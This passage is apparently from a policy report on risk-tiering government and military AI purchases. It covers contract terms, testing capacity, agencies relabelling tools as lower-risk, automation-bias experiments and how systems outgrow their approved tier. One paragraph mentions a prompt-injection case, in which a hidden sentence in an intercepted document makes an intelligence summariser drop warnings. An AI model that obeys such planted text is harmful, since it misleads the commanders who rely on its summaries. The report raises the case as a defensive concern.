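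US agencies have to base their contract terms on Vought's purchasing instructions (M-25-22), which bar vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. The instructions also call for notice before a vendor adds new AI features and for protection against lock-in, such as portable data and transparent prices. For high-impact uses, the contract has to let the agency carry out the minimum practices that the separate high-impact memo requires. The instructions leave much of the wording to agencies, so a contracting officer still has to decide how much notice to demand and can reasonably base that decision on the tier.

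European buyers can start from model contract clauses, which a community of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated in 2025. The high-risk version turns the EU AI Act's main duties into promises from the supplier to the buyer on risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. The light version, for systems outside the high-risk class, keeps much of the same structure but leaves out duties specific to high-risk systems, such as the formal conformity assessment. Both are voluntary attachments to an ordinary contract, which still has to cover price, liability and intellectual property.

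The high-risk version suits the ranking tool, and the light version suits the forecaster. The Act doesn't apply to purely military systems, but a defence ministry could ask the targeting tool's supplier to accept similar duties by adding the high-risk clauses to the contract. This is probably the easiest way for a European ministry to close part of the gap in the law. The ministry would have to replace some terms, since the clauses are written for civilian systems and don't cover enemy attacks.

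### Who may limit the use of a system

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was mainly about use limits. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

The government argues that elected leaders, legislators and military commanders should decide how the armed forces use their tools, because a supplier that can veto a lawful operation has power without public accountability. In practice, if several vendors each write their own restrictions, a headquarters that combines their products may also not know which uses it can rely on, and it can't stop to negotiate during an attack.

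Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough for weapons that operate without a person, and that AI can assemble scattered, lawfully available data into a detailed picture of people's lives, a capability that existing law did not anticipate. A vendor also knows about weaknesses in its model that a buyer doesn't. Manufacturers commonly set operating limits for their equipment, and few people would call an aircraft's maximum load a veto over military policy.

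A contract should separate technical limits from policy limits. A technical limit, such as "not tested in snow", reflects what the evidence supports. The buyer should want as many of these as the vendor can justify, and should be able to lift them by doing the missing tests. A policy limit reflects what the vendor is willing to take part in. Reliability in autonomous weapons is at least partly a technical question, while domestic surveillance is mostly a question for legislators. The government has a stronger claim than the vendor to decide policy questions, but that claim is weaker if the law doesn't address the use and the use is secret.

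Permission for "any lawful use" also does not show that a system is fit for every lawful use. A buyer who secures that wording should still approve the system for one stated use at a time. Otherwise a model that passed tier 2 checks for supply work could be used to propose targets under the same licence, and nobody would be alerted because the contract had not been breached.

A related fear is that a vendor could switch off or alter a system in the middle of an operation, so the White House memorandum, NSPM-11, calls for government approval of such changes. This rule is sound for tier 4 even without a political dispute, because an unannounced update can make the evidence from thousands of trials irrelevant.

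Vendors can fairly object that some changes can't wait. If a company discovers that a hidden sentence in an intercepted document makes the summariser drop warnings, it will want to fix every copy at once. It may also want to suspend a customer who is plainly breaking the law. The memorandum's wording allows for urgent repairs as long as the government approves them, so the contract should name an official who can approve them within hours and specify a short set of tests to run immediately afterwards. The wording is harder to reconcile with a vendor's wish to suspend service. An army can reasonably insist that the vendor take a suspected breach to an inspector general or a court and leave the system running in the meantime.

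### Who can do top-tier testing

Even if a contract gives testers every right they need, they may produce no evidence if there are too few of them. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of major systems. The armed services' agencies run most of the trials, while the director's office approves the plans and reports independently to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

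Hegseth's reason was that much of the office's work duplicated testing elsewhere in the department, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work may have been duplicated, but the services want to field the products they test, so testing by an office outside them is valuable even when it overlaps with their own. AI also adds to the work, because models change more often than aircraft do.

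Suppose ten of the 46 worked only on AI, for 200 days a year each, and properly overseeing one tier 4 purchase took 60 days of staff time. They could handle about 33 purchases a year, and fewer if every major model update needed another review. Whether that is enough depends on how many targeting tools and autonomous weapons the services buy, and the Pentagon's plans suggest that number will grow.

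Congress has ordered a common method that could save some of this effort. Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess and oversee AI models. The law set deadlines of June 2026 for the team, June 2027 for a department-wide assessment framework and January 2028 for assessments of major systems. A programme office that signs a contract now will probably have to write its own test plan, and should reserve the right to repeat the tests under the new framework.

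A shared framework could spare ten offices from testing the same language model for the same basic faults. Each use would still need its own tests, because tests of the model alone provide little evidence about how an officer will use it with one minute to judge a target. The framework also won't supply staff, and the department's Responsible AI Division is too understaffed to cover the shortage.

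Buyers can look elsewhere for reviewers. Canada lets departments draw them from universities, research organisations, other public bodies and specialist companies, and for level IV it adds experts from the national statistics and signals intelligence agencies. Borrowing from another department worked for the immigration model. But the Canadian guide warns that departments which review each other's systems may look biased, and that a reviewer's fee can create a conflict of interest. For classified systems, the need for security clearances leaves far fewer reviewers to choose from.

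If no qualified tester is available, the office should keep the purchase in its tier rather than move it to one it has the means to test. It can wait, or limit the system to exercises and other uses for which it already has evidence. If commanders need the system at once, the office can follow the rule for skipped tasks in Military Standard 882E, which is to record the missing tests as a high risk and have a named senior official accept that risk in writing.

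## How a purchase is described into a lower tier

A purchase's tier determines its testing and contract terms. The tier depends on a description of the system, usually written by someone in the office that wants it. "Ranks applicants" and "helps recruiters organise applications" may both be true of the candidate-ranking tool (purchase B), but only the first description suggests that it needs an outside tester.

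### The 2025 federal inventory

The largest public collection of such descriptions is the inventory of AI uses that US civilian agencies send to OMB, the White House budget office. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries. Agencies marked 445 of them (12%) as high-impact and another 110 as presumed high-impact but found not to be on examination. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file, gives the same three counts, and Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* confirms the total and the high-impact count. AI Analytics warns that searching the file for the words "high-impact" also returns the 110 downgraded entries, which raises the count to 555.

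Some of the 445 labelled uses meet the general definition but aren't on OMB's list of presumed uses, so agencies downgraded at least about a fifth of the uses they recognised as presumed (110 of at most 555). Agencies vary widely in how often they apply the label.

| Agency | Uses reported | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
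| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Veterans Affairs accounts for almost half of all the high-impact uses. Without it, the government-wide share drops from 12% to 7%.

Different missions explain part of the spread. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, whereas much of the work at Health and Human Services (HHS) is funding, regulation and research. But Brookings says HHS also reported 89 health and medical uses, and it would be surprising if almost none of them had much effect on anyone's health.

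A Veterans Affairs spokesman said the department uses AI only as a "support tool" and leaves final decisions on healthcare and benefits to its staff, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government*. Other agencies use much the same description to justify a lower label, but Veterans Affairs still labels most of its uses high-impact.

The reporting rules give agencies an incentive to choose the lower label. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires an agency to answer nine questions about risk management only for fully deployed uses that the agency itself has determined to be high-impact. It also lets agencies report 20 everyday uses collectively, unless they are high-impact. One of these is "summarizing the key points of a lengthy report". If an office used those words to describe a tool that condenses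 disability claimants' medical files, it might never list the tool separately, and outsiders would have no label to dispute.

### The family-separation tool

HHS cares for children whom border officials have separated from their parents. Under a legal settlement, US Customs and Border Protection must send HHS certain facts about each separation. It sends them as free text that sometimes omits required details. HHS uses a system built on Palantir software to pick out the facts and identify any that are missing.

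HHS marked the tool "safety-impacting" in its 2024 entry, *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information*. It wrote that the AI would do the "initial parsing", and that its intake staff would do the final review and ask the border agency for anything missing. In 2025 HHS marked the tool as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'*, the department's reasons were that the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices" and that its outputs aren't "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects.

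Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the margin for error is "extremely low" when those affected are children taken from their parents. He questioned whether HHS had read the definition faithfully or opportunistically, and criticized its justification for being only two sentences long. HHS did not answer questions from FedScoop, which noted that the public information doesn't show whether the label is wrong.

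The department does have a case, because the tool doesn't decide whether a family is reunited, and in 2024 HHS planned to add the extracted information to each child's profile "for reference". If the tool flags a gap that isn't there, somebody makes an unnecessary phone call. An error that hides a gap is more worrying. If the tool enters an uncle's name as the father's, the record looks complete, nobody has a reason to call, and whoever later searches for the father starts with the wrong name. "Final review" could mean that staff read every original notice or only the ones the tool flags as incomplete, and a reviewer would want to know which.

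Human review can't explain why the label changed, because HHS had already described that review in 2024. The rule did change slightly. Both administrations' definitions used the phrase "a principal basis", but the 2024 list of presumed uses also included AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. A tool that influences a decision without being a principal basis for it could therefore have moved to a lower tier even if nobody's view of the facts had changed.

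The description itself changed in another case. HHS receives hundreds of forms a day raising concerns about the safety of children it has released to sponsors, and has too few staff to read them promptly. In 2024 it listed a tool for "triaging" these forms that would also recommend which to handle first. The 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool for "structuring" the forms, with no mention of priorities and almost the same reason for the downgrade. The entries don't show whether HHS removed the recommendations or only changed the wording. If it removed them, a lower label is at least arguable, since the software wouldn't make anyone's form wait longer, but if only the wording changed, the risk is the same as before.

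HHS downgraded 13 presumed high-impact uses in all and marked two as high-impact. It listed both as not yet deployed, although it wrote in one entry that a contractor had begun using the tool in 2024. In 2025, HHS left other uses off the presumed high-impact list entirely, including a planned tool that would read scholarship applicants' essays and "do the first cut at scoring". That tool had been in one of the higher-risk classes in an earlier inventory, and the current definition of high-impact includes access to education.

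### Labels that moved

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of the 207 that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 (85%) kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. The 32 include nine Justice Department uses in law enforcement, among them software that triages threats reported to FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses moved up, including some in healthcare billing and diagnosis.

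These figures are fairly reassuring about tools that kept their names. But matching by name misses any use that an agency retitled, such as the one for the child-safety forms, and an office that redescribes a tool is likely to retitle it too.

More labels changed around 3 April 2026, the deadline for the minimum practices. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Energy Department removed the label from two deployed versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records management system. The Copilot change may well have been right, since staff mostly use office assistants to draft and search.

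Homeland Security revised its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the border agency had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had deleted its earlier description of the tool's safeguards. The department said it downgraded a visa database because it was an advanced search function whose outputs are not a principal basis for any decision, but immigration officers use it to screen visa applications, with facial recognition to detect fraud. The department also moved one airport screening tool up to high-impact.

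An agency can also avoid the requirements by describing a system as less finished than it is, because limited pilots can be exempt from the minimum practices. The immigration enforcement agency went back to listing its number-plate reader as a pilot, though it had been in operation since September 2025. The department didn't explain the change, and it removed the safeguard entries for this tool too.

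In nearly all these cases, outsiders are comparing an agency's statements with its earlier ones. The Small Business Administration is an exception, because its inspector general could question the managers. The agency had left a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic relief loans out of its inventory. Managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, but the inspector general disagreed, pointing out that the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency accepted all six resulting recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

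### New York, California and a sample of 106 systems

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a published bias audit for hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, but employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer who treats a score as one of several equal factors therefore needs no audit, even if the score usually decides who gets an interview.

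In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The researchers didn't conclude that most employers had broken the law, because some may have used no such tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider can't tell these employers from those that broke the law, which the researchers call "null compliance".

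In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a later audit of enforcement. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of the apparent compliance therefore came from weak checking by the city, even though it had the authority to look.

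California's law is broader on paper, because it also covers systems that only "assist" decisions with significant effects. It requires an inventory of "high-risk" automated decision systems across state government. CalMatters, a news organisation, reported in 2025 that nearly 200 state bodies had replied and none had declared one. Yet the state's prison service used software to score people's risk of reoffending, which very likely assists a significant decision. An automated fraud score had also contributed to the unemployment agency stopping payments on 1.1 million claims, about 600,000 of which turned out to be legitimate. Even an honest process with a vague definition should identify a few high-risk systems across 200 organisations, so a total of zero is a warning sign.

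Rules for classifying AI systems can be unclear even to people who aren't trying to get a purchase approved. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute in Germany classified 106 business AI systems under the draft EU AI Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not decide on the other 40%. A buyer could have argued in good faith that any of those undecided systems belonged in the lower tier. The final law and the Commission's draft guidelines have since settled some of these questions, so the share of unclear cases is probably lower now.

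### Disagreement, vague rules and avoidance

A purchase can be placed in a lower tier because people honestly disagree about it, because the rule doesn't settle the case, or because someone worded the description to avoid the requirements. A reviewer needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. A second opinion can resolve a disagreement, and better wording can fix a rule, but when an office is determined to avoid scrutiny, little helps except having someone outside it decide the tier.

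There is strong evidence that the rules are vague. Agencies that describe human involvement in similar terms reach opposite labels, and specialists with nothing at stake couldn't classify two-fifths of a sample. According to FedScoop, the Energy Department recorded a waiver for a tool it had classed as not high-impact, although such a tool has no minimum practices to waive. An agency that was gaming the rules would have little reason to record one. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that "principal basis" may confuse some officials and serve as a loophole for others. She finds it easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test is clearer, but it would also cover the spare-parts forecaster and perhaps the spell-checker, so agencies would need a separate test of consequence.

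Outsiders can recognize honest disagreement mainly when agencies give reasons they can assess. OPM, for example, blames agencies' caution about hiring tools on poor incentives. An employee who tries AI risks being accused of misuse, while other people get the benefits of faster hiring, so many employees do nothing. Filling a federal job takes 87 days on average. That delay is a real problem, and someone who gives it a lot of weight could read the definition narrowly without wanting to hide a risk.

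Deliberate avoidance is the hardest explanation to establish from public records. The downgrades near the deadline and the deleted safeguard entries are consistent with it. But a deadline also prompts people to read the definition, and some will find that they had put a harmless tool in too high a tier. The eight upgrades that Brookings found, and the one at Homeland Security, show that reviews don't always lower the tier. Proving avoidance would require internal evidence, such as successive drafts of the description or an email asking how to reword it. The strongest sign would be a description that changed while the software and the workflow stayed the same.

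Correcting a tier doesn't require proof of intent. An inspector general who finds that a fraud model affects people's loans can say the label is wrong without finding out why managers chose it.

### "A person makes the final decision"

Most of the downgrades above rest on some form of this argument. It isn't legally sufficient on its own in either the US or the EU, but it could still be factually right. If people reliably catch a tool's mistakes, the tool has less influence and a lower tier may be justified. Experiments give some idea of how often people catch them.

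In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how experience with AI affects people's reliance on its advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so the results don't carry over directly to trained officers, but they suggest that a short introductory course could leave operators at the level of knowledge where people are most likely to trust AI too much.

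The closest experiment to purchase B is *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. With no AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases where the bias was severe. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, who were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. A recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time cannot easily notice that a whole group is missing.

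Expertise helps people catch wrong AI advice, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. When the advice was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

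In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They didn't find that people followed an algorithm more than they followed identical advice from a human expert. This is good evidence against the idea that officials are especially deferential to machines. But officials may still follow an algorithm that is wrong, because people also defer to human experts who are wrong.

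Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, draws the strongest conclusion from research of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He thinks the policies also do harm, because a promise of oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors to the front-line employee. He would require agencies to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then examine that evidence before the system goes into use.

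His proposal would be slow and expensive for a parts forecaster, but for the upper tiers he seems right about where the burden of proof should lie. The experiments make it unreasonable to assume that human review works, though they don't show that it always fails. A buyer who wants credit for human review should therefore bring evidence from the people who will do the reviewing.

### When human review reduces risk

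Review worked at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners used a model that scored the risk to a child. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they didn't have to rely on the score alone. They could also depart from the recommendation, though in some cases they needed a supervisor's approval.

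Officials need independent information and authority, but neither is much use without time. Suppose the ranking tool handles 500 applications a day, and reading each one in full, as expected under Kupor's hiring memo, takes ten minutes. Reading them all would take 83 hours a day, the work of more than ten full-time officials. If the personnel office has only three recruiters, it is not doing the review described in its downgrade, even if its procedure requires it.

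*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo et al., 2024) found that people judged simulated court cases more accurately if they recorded their own view before seeing the AI's mistaken advice. An office can adopt this practice cheaply for a sample of cases, which also gives it a record of what its staff would have decided without the AI.

The remaining requirement is to measure how often reviewers override the tool, and whether they are right to. A low override rate means little by itself, because an excellent tool needs few corrections, so the buyer has to compare it with an independent estimate of the tool's errors. Suppose recruiters override 12 of 2,000 recommendations, or 0.6%, while a panel that rereads a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's output finds that 5% of the tool's recommendations are wrong. Even if all 12 overrides were correct, the recruiters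 missed about 88 of roughly 100 errors, and those errors affected real applicants. A high override rate isn't necessarily better, since recruiters may also reject good recommendations out of prejudice.

With such figures, a reviewer can judge how much human review reduces B's influence. A lower tier might be fair if the recruiters had caught 90 of the 100 errors, but if they caught 12, B's output is in effect the final decision.

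### Signs a reviewer can look for

The signs below show where to ask for more information than the description gives. None of them proves that a tier is wrong, and most have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The same reason appears for several different tools | The tools do similar work, or the office used a template | The facts of this workflow, including who reads what and for how long |
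| The file describes a narrower task than the vendor's marketing does | The office bought only some of the features | Proof that the other features are switched off, and who can switch them on |
| Reviewers almost never override the tool | The tool is very accurate | An error rate from people who haven't seen the tool's output |
| Officials' written reasons repeat the tool's reasons | The tool was right and the official was brief | The evidence in the original documents, for a sample of cases |
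| The title or the verbs changed but the software didn't | The office corrected a clumsy description | Both versions, and a list of what changed in the workflow |
| A working system becomes a "pilot" again | The office found a fault and reduced its use | The number of users and cases before and after, and an end date |

Boilerplate may become more common in federal hiring, because Kupor supplies model wording for the determination that a tool isn't high-impact. The template has a blank for "the specific facts of the workflow", and he says that only documented facts can overcome the presumption. A determination that included those facts would be better than the two sentences HHS published. One that states only that officials independently review the output gives the template's conclusion without the facts needed to support it. The template also commits the agency to reconsider if an audit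 shows that the review isn't working as documented, a commitment worth including in any downgrade.

Suppose the personnel office writes in its file for purchase B that the tool "organises applications to support recruiters", while the vendor promises "your best 20 candidates in minutes" in its brochure. The reviewer can test the office's description by asking what happens to the applicant in two-hundredth place. If nobody reads that application, the decision statement should record that the tool rejects applicants, and the reviewer should score it on that basis.

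## How a purchase outgrows its tier after approval

A purchase can also end up in the wrong tier even if the office described it accurately at first. The system may later gain authority, become part of a larger system, reach new users or change after an update without anyone scoring it again.

### Growth in authority: the Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of growing authority involves MCAS, a non-AI flight-control program on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the original version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds and in conditions that airline flights don't normally meet.

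Aircraft engineers classify failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. In a 2014 email about MCAS failures, a Boeing employee called them "minor" if the pilots got a cockpit alert and "major" if they didn't. Boeing later dropped the dedicated alert. It did not rate the hazard of an unintended activation high enough in its formal assessment to require backups such as a second sensor, so MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

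The rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. They typically took about four seconds in Boeing's simulator, but in 2012 one test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing used such tests to help justify its hazard category, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Boeing never gave the ten-second result to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, because no rule specifically required it to.

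In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing's managers approved a redesign of MCAS that let it activate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original limit. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The committee couldn't establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

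After the redesign, the hazard rating and the single sensor needed another review. But Boeing did not update the certification plans, or some of the safety documents, to describe the expanded function, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an official panel that examined the certification. Independent scrutiny also shrank as the FAA delegated more of the certification to Boeing, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The next month the FAA handed over approval of the stabiliser safety analysis, which it had originally kept. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

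A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, false readings from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators then grounded the model worldwide.

The official investigations mostly agree on why nobody caught the change. The technical review found that disconnected groups had received information about MCAS in fragments. According to Courthouse News, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the revision, but certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. A later inspector general's report, quoted by The Columbian, said that the FAA "relies on the manufacturer to identify which changes from previous aircraft models are significant", and Boeing had not identified MCAS as one. The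 House committee found that in 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might have a "greater certification and training impact".

Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the expanded design many times, and that FAA staff had observed it in flight tests. This is compatible with the inspector general's finding, because the FAA staff who knew about the design were apparently not the ones deciding how closely to examine MCAS.

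An AI purchase's tier depends on the limits the reviewer assumed, so whoever set the tier has to be told when those limits change, preferably not only by the vendor. Suppose the candidate-ranking tool (purchase B) at first hides the lowest-ranked 20% of 500 daily applications, and the personnel office later changes the setting to 80%. The number of unread applications rises from 100 to 400 a day without any change to the software. An approval elsewhere is also weak evidence, because the limits there may have been different. Boeing had already put MCAS on a military tanker, but that version used at least two sensors, had limited power and moved the stabiliser only once per activation.

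The comparison is limited because MCAS followed fixed rules, and its authority was a number of degrees that any engineer could look up. An AI system's influence usually has no comparable measure, so the buyer has to choose a substitute, such as the share of cases nobody reads. The 2016 redesign is also only part of the explanation. The ten-second reaction and the reliance on one sensor came before it, so the first rating was already doubtful.

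### Splitting one decision across several purchases

Suppose a personnel office buys three products over 18 months. A data-cleaning tool removes duplicate and incomplete applications, a ranking tool sorts the rest, and a dashboard shows recruiters the top 50. The office can truthfully write that the first tool doesn't judge merit, the second doesn't reject anyone, and the dashboard only displays results. But if 1,000 people apply and the cleaning tool removes 80 applications, the dashboard leaves out another 870. No recruiter reads those 950 applications, and no single file describes the system that excluded them.

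The European Commission's draft guidelines would have reviewers assess connected systems like these together, but reviewers can do so only if they know the systems are connected. The office may have split the purchase innocently, for example because the money came from different budgets, or it may have done so because three small files attract less scrutiny than one large one.

Economists have measured how buyers respond to price thresholds. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) studied a Czech reform that let public bodies choose which companies could bid for contracts below certain values. Without manipulation, the number of contracts should change smoothly as their value rises, so a spike just below a threshold suggests that officials adjusted the values. Because some spikes have other causes, such as a preference for round numbers, Palguta and Pertold's working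 paper, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, compared contract values before and after the reform. It found clusters just below the new thresholds for construction and services, and weaker ones for goods. Among the manipulated contracts, the probability that a company with anonymous owners won tripled.

The pattern appears in more than one country. In EU data on more than two million contracts, 10% to 13% of the public bodies examined were very likely to be placing contracts just below thresholds. The practice isn't always harmful. In one set of public works contracts, manipulation reduced the number of bidders but also delays and cost overruns, and results got worse after a reform curbed it.

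All this evidence is about price, not AI risk. Anyone can plot contract values and look for a spike just below a threshold, but most AI tiers come from a written judgement, which can't be plotted in the same way. Canada's published point scores might be an exception. Still, the studies make it reasonable to expect more purchases on the side of a tier boundary that requires less work from buyers. When a purchase falls just below a boundary, the reviewer should ask what else the office has bought for the same decision.

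### One licence for drafting and intelligence analysis

A general-purpose licence can outgrow its tier without any further purchase. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August. All three may handle sensitive unclassified information.

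According to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026), an official said in September that about 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used the portal and roughly half a million used it almost every day. A day after that article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another official account. The 1.7 million figure was probably out of date, since Fortune (2026) had already published it at the start of the month.

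Much of the work is routine. Staff use the portal to fill in travel forms, write job descriptions and prepare policy documents. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described drafting an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to DefenseScoop (2026). But the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, says that within six months of the launch staff had also deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which are assistants set up for particular tasks. Harper reports that officials plan to put frontier models on secret and top-secret networks too. An analyst on those networks could then summarise intelligence with the same kind of assistant that a clerk uses for travel forms.

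A buyer could assign the tier to the licence, to each use or to the user's role.

| What gets the tier | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | One decision covers everybody | Either travel forms need the tests meant for intelligence work, or intelligence work gets the tests meant for travel forms |
| Use | The tier follows the consequence | Staff invent uses faster than reviewers can examine them |
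| User's role | The system can enforce it through log-ins and access to data | An analyst also fills in travel forms, and a clerk may help with an urgent intelligence summary |

Tiering by use is right in principle, but reviewing every use individually doesn't scale. An office with 600 reviewer-days a year would need about 167 years to spend one day on each of 100,000 agents. A workable arrangement is to put the licence in a low tier with a list of excluded uses, and restrict access to data and tools by role. The office would then separately review any use that supports an operational or personnel decision, and any agent shared outside the team that built it.

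US civilian agencies follow a similar logic when they disclose their AI uses. They can report everyday uses, such as writing first drafts, collectively, but OMB requires a separate entry for any use that an agency determines is high-impact.

This is a sensible way to keep the inventory readable. An OMB official told a conference covered by FedScoop that more than three-quarters of the large agencies have given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. But the exception works only if somebody notices when a first draft has become the basis for a decision. A collective entry includes no questions about the system's outputs or data, so it gives nobody a reason to look. The inventory rules also exempt the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so GenAI.mil doesn't need an entry.

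New uses don't always call for a higher tier. The Maven Smart System has spread from intelligence and operations into logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists target management and generative AI among its functions. Budgeting uses shouldn't have to pass the tests required for targeting, but a low tier set for budgeting shouldn't cover targeting. Formal controls can also arrive late. Bloomberg (2026) reported on a Pentagon memo of March 2026, which said that making Maven a formal programme would enable rigorous testing standards and clear accountability. US forces were already using it widely against Iran by then.

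### Updates and new tools under the same contract

The software can also change while its users and uses stay the same. In March 2026, three months after the GenAI.mil portal opened, Google added a feature for building agents to its existing Gemini service there (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). When ChatGPT joined, the Pentagon announced that more features would follow over time. Anyone who had tested either product only as a chat window would have to test the new functions separately.

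A system can keep its name while the model inside it changes. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic's products, which a federal judge ruled illegal in August, applied to the Claude model inside Maven. Any replacement would make different mistakes, so tests of Maven with Claude would be weak evidence of how it performs with the new model.

Average accuracy can hide such a difference. Suppose the intelligence summariser (purchase C) processes 10,000 reports, of which 200 contain an urgent warning. The old model omits two warnings and makes 400 minor errors, while the new one omits ten and makes 250. The vendor can truthfully advertise 35% fewer errors, although the headquarters now misses five times as many warnings.

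An update like this calls for new tests, but the tier often stays the same because the decision and the human checks haven't changed. A new tool is more likely to raise the tier. If the summariser gains permission to send its summaries to other units by itself, they may go out without anyone reading them first, which gives it more influence even if the summaries are as accurate as before.

### Triggers for deciding the tier again

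Each mechanism leaves traces in records that the organisation probably keeps already.

| Mechanism | Re-tiering trigger | Logs | Budgets | Change requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in authority | More cases go through without a person, or reviewers have less time or information | Shorter gaps between output and approval | Fewer reviewer posts | A higher cut-off, or automatic approval |
| Splitting | One system's output feeds another, or a new purchase supports the same decision | Automated accounts that read another system's output | Several small orders from one office | A new data feed |
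| General-purpose licence | New user groups, more sensitive data, or an agent shared outside its team | Log-ins from new units, or new kinds of files | Licences transferred to an operational unit | Access to a classified network |
| Model change | A new model version or tool | A new version number, or different results on a fixed set of test cases | A higher bill for the same number of users | The vendor's release notes |

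Budgets are especially useful because the people who prepare them usually aren't trying to influence the tier. A programme office may keep writing "analysts review every summary" for years, but the staffing budget shows whether it still employs enough analysts to do so.

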